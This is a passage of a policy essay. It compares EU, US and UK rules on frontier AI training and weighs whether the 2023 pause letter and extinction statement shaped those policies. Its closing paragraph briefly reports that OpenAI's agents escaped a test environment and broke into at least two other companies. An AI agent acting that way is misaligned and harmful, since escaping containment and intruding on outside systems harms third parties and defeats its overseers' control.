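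Developers of systems that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

These duties applied to every foundation model, whatever its size. Parliament did not set a compute threshold, but it wanted a new European AI Office to issue guidance on what counts as a "large training run" and to record and monitor the runs it knew about. The proposal came very close to the tracking the pause letter had requested, but it did not include a power to halt a run.

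The member states' governments then had to agree, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They worried about the effect on European developers, including two promising ones, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December that kept binding duties but divided models into two tiers.

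The final law, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model". All developers of such models must write documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold to the list.

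Parliament got more precise rules for the largest models, but it lost the heavier duties on smaller ones and the planned record of large training runs. However, developers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold.

### The European AI Office

The Commission set up the AI Office within its own technology department in early 2024, although Parliament had envisioned an independent EU body. The office still has the same name in late 2026 and is the only one of the three organisations with all three powers, at least formally.

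The Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents from a developer of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

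The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has therefore had its enforcement powers for only four months and cannot yet use them fully on older models.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
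| First name | Foundation Model Taskforce | AI Safety Institute | AI Office |
| Latest name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Office |
| May study models | Yes, if developers agree | Yes, if developers agree | Yes |
| May demand information | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| May stop training | No | No | No |
| May stop a release | No | No, though the White House has done so by other means | Yes, within the EU |

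### The American executive order

Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order is more than a hundred pages long and covers subjects from immigration to housing, but only a short part concerns the most powerful models. Biden based that part on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents require information from industry for national defence.

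Companies developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. The order defined such a cluster as a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

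Biden's order let officials demand information but not stop anything. A company could report a planned training run, report alarming test results and release the model anyway. The order was still the only measure of 2023 that let American officials learn of a training run before it was finished without relying on the developer's goodwill.

The reporting thresholds were provisional, and the commerce department could revise them. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never put the reporting duty into law, so Trump could end it by revoking the order. Three days later he signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

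After Biden's order ended, California's legislature used the order's 10^26 threshold in a law that took effect in January 2026. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The law restores some of the transparency Biden wanted, in the state where most of the leading laboratories are based. It does not let state officials block a training run either.

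### Britain's choice not to legislate

Sunak's ministers declined to legislate in 2023. Labour promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by December 2026. The argument against a bill has changed in the meantime.

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a law on frontier AI could lose Britain access to the most advanced models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal duty to test models before release as counter-productive. Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had said that such testing should become the norm. On the same BBC programme as Reynolds, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause in training.

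Reynolds can point to a real difficulty, which is that Britain has few leading developers of its own and needs the newest American models both to defend its networks and to know what attackers can do with them. If a company responded to a British law by keeping its models out of the country, Britain would lose the use of them but still face any danger they posed. Officials also fear that a new regulator might lead American companies to end the security institute's early access to their models.

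However, the evidence that regulation drives models away is modest. Smith (2026), who worries that it does, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The research found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU has an AI law and Britain does not, so the law can account for at most part of the four-point difference, unless British rules on other subjects had already deterred developers.

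His case became weaker still in September 2026, when the institute lost access to American models even though Britain had been careful not to regulate them. A legal duty might not have preserved that access either, since a company caught between a British demand and a White House request would probably have obeyed the White House. But Britain has some leverage over a company that wants to sell a model there, and Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in the country.

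Byrne's cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee praised the security institute but stressed that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, the members wrote, does not guarantee that the institute will see models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company assess a model differently. They list ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access to models, the lack of controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models, and the lack of power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

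The White House promises and the Bletchley agreement largely did not address the important concern about companies' internal use of their models. A company can do a great deal with a model it never releases, including build the next one. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to govern such uses.

Peers had asked for something similar in September, when they urged the government to take emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, objects that Britain would also need to rely less on foreign technology. A minister could use a kill switch to block a foreign model in Britain, but its developer could still run it abroad.

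The government has meanwhile taken a small step towards legal powers. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. On Smith's much broader reading, if an energy company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose penalties.

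The two descriptions are compatible, because ministers can take a broad power and intend to use it narrowly. If Smith is right about its scope, the clause would give British officials their first power to demand information from the developers of the most capable models. It would also be hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning seven weeks later that regulation might drive those developers away. The duty would depend on where a company's model was in use, so it could not apply to a model still in training that no essential service had bought.

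### One training run under four policies

Where lawmakers set the threshold affects which models the rules cover. A general-purpose language model trained with 5×10^25 operations, for example, would exceed the European threshold but not the American one.

Under the pause letter, the company would have had to stop for at least six months, and longer if the shared safety protocols were not ready. Its planned run is about 2.4 times as large as GPT-4's, which Epoch estimates took about 2.1×10^25 operations. Multiplying GPT-3's roughly 3.14×10^23 operations by seventy, the ratio the Future of Life Institute cited in 2023, gives a similar figure of 2.2×10^25. Even if GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch estimates, the planned run would still be larger.

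Developers have since made training much more efficient, so a model trained today with 2×10^25 operations, no more than GPT-4 used, could be far more capable than GPT-4. A pause based on a fixed compute limit would therefore have allowed more capable models each year.

The AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25, and the run is five times that. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training begins. It can argue that its model is unusual and does not present systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The company must then carry out the required tests, risk reduction and security work. Training can continue throughout. If the company never offers the model in Europe, the law mostly does not apply to it.

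Biden's order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, twice the size of this run, so the model itself would not have required the company to report anything to the government. If the company had trained the model mainly on biological sequences, a lower threshold would have applied, and the run would have been five hundred times that threshold. There has been no federal threshold since January 2025, and the run is also below California's threshold.

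The order's rule on computing clusters might still have required the company to report. A cluster at the reporting threshold could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, or 4×10^19 per second. At that speed the run would take 5×10^25 ÷ 4×10^19 = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 and a half days. The same run on a cluster a tenth as large would take nearly five months, and the company would have had nothing to report.

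British policy sets no threshold above which a company must tell the government about a training run, either before or after it. The AI Security Institute can ask to test the finished model, but the company can decline.

| Policy | Threshold in operations | Size of the run compared with it | Must the company tell officials? | Must it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | About 2.1×10^25, by Epoch's estimate | 2.4 times | Yes, the pause was to be verifiable | Yes, for at least six months |
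| AI Act | 10^25 | 5 times | Yes | No |
| Biden's order, until January 2025 | 10^26 | Half | Only about a large enough cluster | No |
| British policy | None | Not applicable | No | No |

The US threshold was ten times higher than the EU's, a gap that leading models could cross in about a year and a half, since Epoch estimates that the compute used to train them has grown four to five times a year. Biden's staff set their threshold above every model then known so that it would apply to the next generation, while European negotiators chose one that GPT-4 had probably already exceeded. By the middle of 2025, Epoch had counted more than thirty models above the European threshold, and a training run of 5×10^25 operations was no longer unusual.

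### Is any of this a conditional halt?

A conditional halt stops a developer from continuing unless it meets a stated condition, such as passing a safety test. The pause letter's signatories wanted such a halt on training, with shared safety protocols as the condition.

The AI Act comes closest. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market and fine a developer that disobeys, so a company that cannot control the risks may lose its European customers. But developers do not need permission before releasing a model, and officials then have to find the problem and show that it is serious. If anyone can download the model, a recall may achieve little because nobody can retrieve the copies.

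OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They agreed to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment covers training, and it is firmer than the similar one that companies made in Seoul because the AI Office can consider the code when it checks whether a company is complying with the law. Each company still defines "acceptable" and makes the first judgement, and a developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did.

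American officials have stopped models from reaching users, whereas European officials have only had the power to do so since August. The June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models took effect immediately and bound a leading laboratory. But it had no published conditions, so other developers could not know how to avoid a similar ban, and a president who wanted to win the race could lift it whenever it became inconvenient.

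Britain has the most experienced testers of the three but no power to halt a model. Even if its institute concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the company would still decide whether to release it.

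## Whether the letter and the statement changed policy

By the end of 2023 Britain had a safety institute, the United States had an executive order on AI, and EU negotiators had agreed to put duties on the developers of large models. All of this came after the pause letter and the extinction statement. But ChatGPT had already alarmed many of the same officials, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter or the statement caused these policies.

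The letter or the statement changed policy if it led a government to do something it would not otherwise have done, or to act sooner or differently. Officials' words alone do not count as a change in policy. Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction statement to the European Parliament, but that would count only if the statement changed what the AI Act required or when the Act passed.

### Four tests of influence

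Anyone can put four questions to a measure that might owe something to either text:

1. Had officials planned it before the text appeared? The pause letter became public on 28 March 2023, so it cannot have started anything that was under way before 29 March. For the extinction statement the cut-off is 30 May.
2. Does an official document cite the text?
3. Do people who worked on the measure credit the text?
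4. Would other events explain the measure just as well?

If a government planned a measure before the letter or statement appeared, that text cannot have been the measure's origin, though it may still have influenced later changes. A citation shows only that officials knew about the text. For example, Scully called a planned British risk-monitoring team "aligned" with the letter, but the team was proposed in a white paper published the day after the letter, so civil servants must have drafted the proposal before the letter appeared. Insiders' accounts can also be unreliable, because insiders can misjudge their own motives or have reasons to give or withhold credit.

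The fourth test is the hardest to pass, because the letter and the measures may have had the same cause. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the letter, and politicians might have reacted to GPT-4 when they did even if none of them had read the letter.

| Case in 2023 | Planned before the text? | Official citation? | Credit from insiders? | Other explanations | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
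| Letter of the 12 members, 17 April | No sign of it | Yes, of the pause letter | Yes, from the members themselves | Weak | The pause letter prompted it |
| White House meeting, 4 May | Not known, though related work was under way | No | None on record | Strong | Possible but unproven |
| British taskforce | Yes, by 15 March | Not as a reason for founding it | No | Strong | None on its creation, perhaps some on its turn to safety |
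| Bletchley summit | An old idea, but no known plan | Sunak quoted the extinction statement a week before | Disputed | Strong | Probably some on its emphasis |
| Foundation-model amendments | Yes, in draft | Only in the 12 members' letter | Partly | Strong | Perhaps made them firmer |

### The two European cases

Twelve members of the European Parliament wrote a letter in reply to the pause letter, so theirs would not have existed without it. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, counted the reply among the pause letter's effects, according to Hurst's *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*. Hurst calls it a formal reply from the European Parliament, but the twelve wrote only for themselves. The reply did not itself change policy, so its effect depends on whether the members then wrote a different law.

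EU lawmakers were already writing an AI law when the pause letter appeared. The member states had agreed in December 2022 that the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI in some form, and Euractiv reported in mid-March 2023 that Parliament's lead negotiators had drafted duties for its providers. A Reuters story on the twelve members' letter, published in The Jerusalem Post, reported that the committee hoped to agree its position on the 108-page bill by 26 April. That left four weeks for the pause letter to influence the committee's position.

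Brakel also told Hurst that the institute had wanted the law to cover GPT-type systems since the Commission proposed it in 2021, when the latest model was GPT-3. If the institute influenced the amendments, two years of ordinary lobbying may have mattered more than the letter. The letter could still have helped the negotiators win over colleagues who doubted that the law should apply to models directly. The best evidence that the letter affected a binding law is that the twelve members promised rules for foundation models in the same text in which they answered the institute. This evidence is only suggestive, because the members would have had to finish the same negotiation anyway.

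### The White House meeting

American officials had already done a lot of work on AI by the time Kamala Harris met the four company heads. TechTarget noted that Senator Gary Peters had led a hearing on AI's risks and opportunities in March, before the letter, and that the government had published plans for a national AI research resource. In April the administration asked the public for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable.

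None of this shows when someone decided to invite the company heads. The meeting came five weeks after the letter, which is about right for a response, and Jean-Pierre had had to answer questions about the letter. But the guest list suggests a different cause, the success of ChatGPT. Officials had wanted leaders in consumer products, whereas the letter was about whoever could train the most powerful models. The extinction statement cannot have influenced the meeting, because it came out 26 days later.

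### The taskforce and the summit

The creation of the British taskforce fails the first test. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), quotes the taskforce's original aim of ensuring "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models. According to TIME, the technology investor Matt Clifford helped design it that spring on the model of Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce.

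The British government's turn towards safety in June is more likely to have been influenced by the letter or the statement. Ian Hogarth's signature on the pause letter did not stop ministers from putting him in charge of the Foundation Model Taskforce, and it may have helped him get the job. But they could also have chosen him because of his Financial Times article alone.

The summit has the most complicated history of the five. In 2018, a House of Lords committee suggested holding a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) adds that Britain's Alan Turing Institute had worked with the Council of Europe on assessing AI's impacts since 2020. British officials were therefore used to an international role in AI, though not one concerned with extinction.

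Ritchie and colleagues, drawing on the journalist Vincent Manancourt's reporting, write that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed existential risk with Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead a summit. If they suggested this at their joint meeting on 24 May, the idea did not come from the extinction statement, which appeared six days later. One commenter on the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023) was already celebrating a shift in the "political narrative" on 25 May. The statement's signatories may have had more influence through private conversations than through the statement itself.

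The statement appeared just before Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, and people at the time connected the two. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" the prime minister into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) quotes Dragoş Tudorache, the co-rapporteur on the AI Act, as saying that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the March letter, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel".

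Tudorache was not an insider in London, and he was promoting a rival approach. The order of events also does not establish cause. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, was closer to the decision. He said in the same article that Sunak chose to focus on existential risk because he did not want to duplicate the G7's work. White had his own reason to make the choice sound methodical, but the two accounts are compatible. A government looking for a subject the G7 was not covering would find extinction risk more attractive after hundreds of experts had called reducing that risk a global priority.

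The Center for Data Innovation, which considered the doomsday scenarios speculative, complained that Britain had invited both the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety to the summit and put loss of control at the top of the agenda. Its account is useful because, as a critic, it had no reason to flatter the organisers. The invitations show that the two groups had gained access, and Sunak's use of the statement in his speech a week before the summit shows that its wording had reached him. He would probably have held a summit without the statement, though that is much less certain.

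### ChatGPT and Hinton

By early 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. The British white paper, written before the letter appeared, discussed foundation models and concluded that specific rules would be premature. China offers a rough comparison, because its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI about two weeks after the letter. It is very unlikely that an American non-profit prompted those rules, or that officials wrote them in two weeks. If the technology alone could lead the Chinese government to act that quickly, it could have done the same for the EU or the American government.

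Academic studies of the period mostly start from the release of generative AI models. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) found that the British government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and a frame of "threat to humanity's public interest". Cheung dates the start of the crisis to the release of these models in late 2022 and early 2023. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* starts with ChatGPT's launch and examines the G7 process, the OECD's reports and the Bletchley summit.

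Both studies examine how policymakers framed the problem. This is a good way to detect a change in official language, but it cannot separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's, because the letter helped create that framing. Still, Cheung's finding counts against the view that the technology alone explains the change. ChatGPT might have led ministers to worry mainly about copyright or cheating in schools, and somebody had to persuade them that AI put humanity at risk.

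*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) used opinion pieces published in leading newspapers since the early 2010s to study who did the persuading in Sweden. It found, preliminarily, that academics led the debate while politicians were relatively quiet. That fits the organisers' theory of how scientists' worries reach the public, but opinion pages overrepresent people inclined to write for newspapers, and Sweden did not adopt any of the five measures on its own. *Why They're Worried* (2023) asked signatories, among other things, whether they were satisfied with the letter's reception. Their answers can explain why people signed but not what officials did next.

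Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. He had left to speak freely about AI's dangers and said he partly regretted his life's work. The news came too late to affect the twelve members' letter or the taskforce's creation, and only three days before the White House meeting. It could have affected the summit, but Hinton was also the first signatory of the extinction statement, so his influence is almost impossible to separate from the statement's.

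### What the polls asked

Pollsters in spring 2023 built their questions around the letter and the statement, so the two texts partly shaped the poll results. Public opinion as measured by those polls was therefore not a fully independent pressure on governments.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites 2023 polls in which about 60% of respondents supported the six-month pause and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. YouGov tried several wordings of the pause question. In one early April version, it told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter and feared profound risks to society, then asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Someone who had never heard of GPT-4 could say yes out of respect for the experts, and "some kinds" is far vaguer than the letter's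 threshold.

The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of 2,407 American respondents supported the extinction statement. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports this as support for "the Pause letters", its label for both texts, but the survey asked about the statement's single sentence, so it is no evidence of support for a pause. Respondents, like governments, could agree with that sentence without committing themselves to much.

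Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in September 2023 that the polls had "really changed" since the letter, and that two-thirds of Americans now wanted some kind of pause. The institute claimed that 80% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. If about 60% already backed a pause in the spring, a rise to two-thirds is small and could result from asking a different question. No government adopted a pause, but majorities of that size may have made it safer for politicians to discuss one.

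### Lobbyists and advisers

In 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission on AI as civil society did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay urging more advocacy. The number of meetings shows how much access industry had, not whether its lobbying succeeded. Brakel said that large technology companies had lobbied hard against covering GPT-type systems, arguing that only the businesses using a system know its context. He replied that a hospital that buys a chatbot cannot know what is inside it, so the developer should share the liability. Parliament adopted duties for developers despite the lobbying.

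Company lobbying cannot explain the foundation-model amendments, because they went against much of what the companies lobbied for. It explains the voluntary promises at the White House much better, and if Manancourt's reporting is right, company heads also helped bring about the summit.

Like the companies, AI-safety groups had money and contacts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper sceptical of one of the main arguments for extinction risk, notes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million. The paper dates the gift to 2024, when the press reported it, but the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin made it in 2021, so the institute had ample money to press its case before anyone signed the letter. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI-safety work, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices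 and federal agencies.

Such links show that people worried about extinction could reach officials without an open letter. Critics also cite them as evidence that a small network captured policy, but the links do not show that officials followed the network's advice. ITPro Today contrasts Biden's focus on bias, jobs and national security in October 2023 with Sunak's focus on catastrophe, which suggests that the White House often did not follow it. The network matters here mainly as another possible cause of policy changes. Some of the same people advised governments, financed campaigns and signed the letter or the statement, so the two texts may have been among the network's tools rather than a separate influence.

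### Did the letter fail?

The letter failed to bring about the pause that was its first request, and laboratories went on training. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI?* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a "firing gun" and listed Amazon's investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic among the advances of the following six months. The comparison is unfair if it means that the letter caused the rush, because ChatGPT had already given investors sufficient reason.

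Tegmark judged the letter by a different standard. In April 2023 he told Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that a key goal was "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". He said people had wanted to discuss the subject but feared looking like "paranoid Luddites". In September he repeated this to Albergotti (2023) in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, adding that he had never expected an immediate pause.

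The April interview makes it less likely that he chose an easier target after missing the first one, because he gave it less than three weeks after the letter called for a six-month pause. But the letter asked laboratories to pause "immediately", and readers could not have known that one of its organisers did not expect the laboratories to do so.

Reviewers at six months were similarly divided. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that the British summit offered the best chance of "slowing down" development, which Axios noted was a subtle change from his original goal. He called the White House promises "not nearly up to the task" and hoped for American legislation in 2024, which did not come. In an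 interview with MIT Technology Review reposted by AIPressRoom, Tegmark claimed success in shifting the debate but complained that America still had "no meaningful regulation". The Guardian (2023) reported his view that the companies had refused to stop because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

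A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had "if anything" sped up, while governments had produced a "flurry of regulatory activity". His examples were Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act. The institute's newsletter went further and described "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". But it attributed the AI Act to "years of dedication and hard work", which is more accurate than crediting the letter.

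People who say the letter failed and people who say it succeeded can both be right, because they are judging it by different measures. The first group looks at whether laboratories trained larger models, and the second at what people felt able to discuss. Neither measure shows whether policy changed. If a government imposed strict audits on every laboratory but training continued, the letter would still have failed by the first measure. It would have succeeded by the second if politicians talked about extinction every week without passing a law.

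Neither measure is a good guide to policy. Tegmark told Albergotti that after the letter "you started getting hearings in the Senate", but Peters had already held one earlier in March. The letter was cited at a Senate hearing in April, and the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in a Commons debate on data protection, where he argued that companies must show their systems are safe. Both citations are evidence that the letter prompted discussion. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law afterwards, and Britain kept the approach Collins had criticised.

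### Later verdicts

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the creation of new institutions by 2025, after experts raised the alarm in 2023, as a sign that fear of losing control drives state policy. It also warns that greater concern "does not necessarily translate" into a shift in policymaking. The warning is better supported, since several of the institutions grew out of plans that had other purposes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns as evidence that making the public care about an issue can put it on the political agenda. This supports Tegmark's strategy in general but does not show that it worked in 2023.

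The extinction statement has stayed in use longer than the letter. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* recommends that campaigners cite it, because an advocate who tells a lawmaker that Nobel laureates and company heads have said AI could cause extinction can rely on their authority instead of having to prove the claim on the spot. But the coalition behind the statement has since broken up. In a post reproduced in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark contrasts the widely signed statement with a later split between people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want to race at all.

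When Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) recalled the 2023 letter and noted that humans were still around and unemployment was only 4.3%. These facts don't show whether the letter changed policy. They are also only weak evidence about whether the letter was right, because its signatories wanted to prevent dangers from future systems and had not predicted a catastrophe by 2026.

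A month later, company employees made the request that most resembles the pause letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies, asks the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research themselves. It does not ask anyone to stop yet. Nobody from OpenAI signed the 2023 letter, but Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording of the new one. Hoffman thought the 2023 letter had hurt its authors' credibility with developers, but any damage did not last.

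Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change of mood to events of that spring and summer. Anthropic's Mythos model found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, and Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The 2023 letter and statement may have made it easier for employees to say in public that development was too fast, but these events gave them much stronger reasons to say it.
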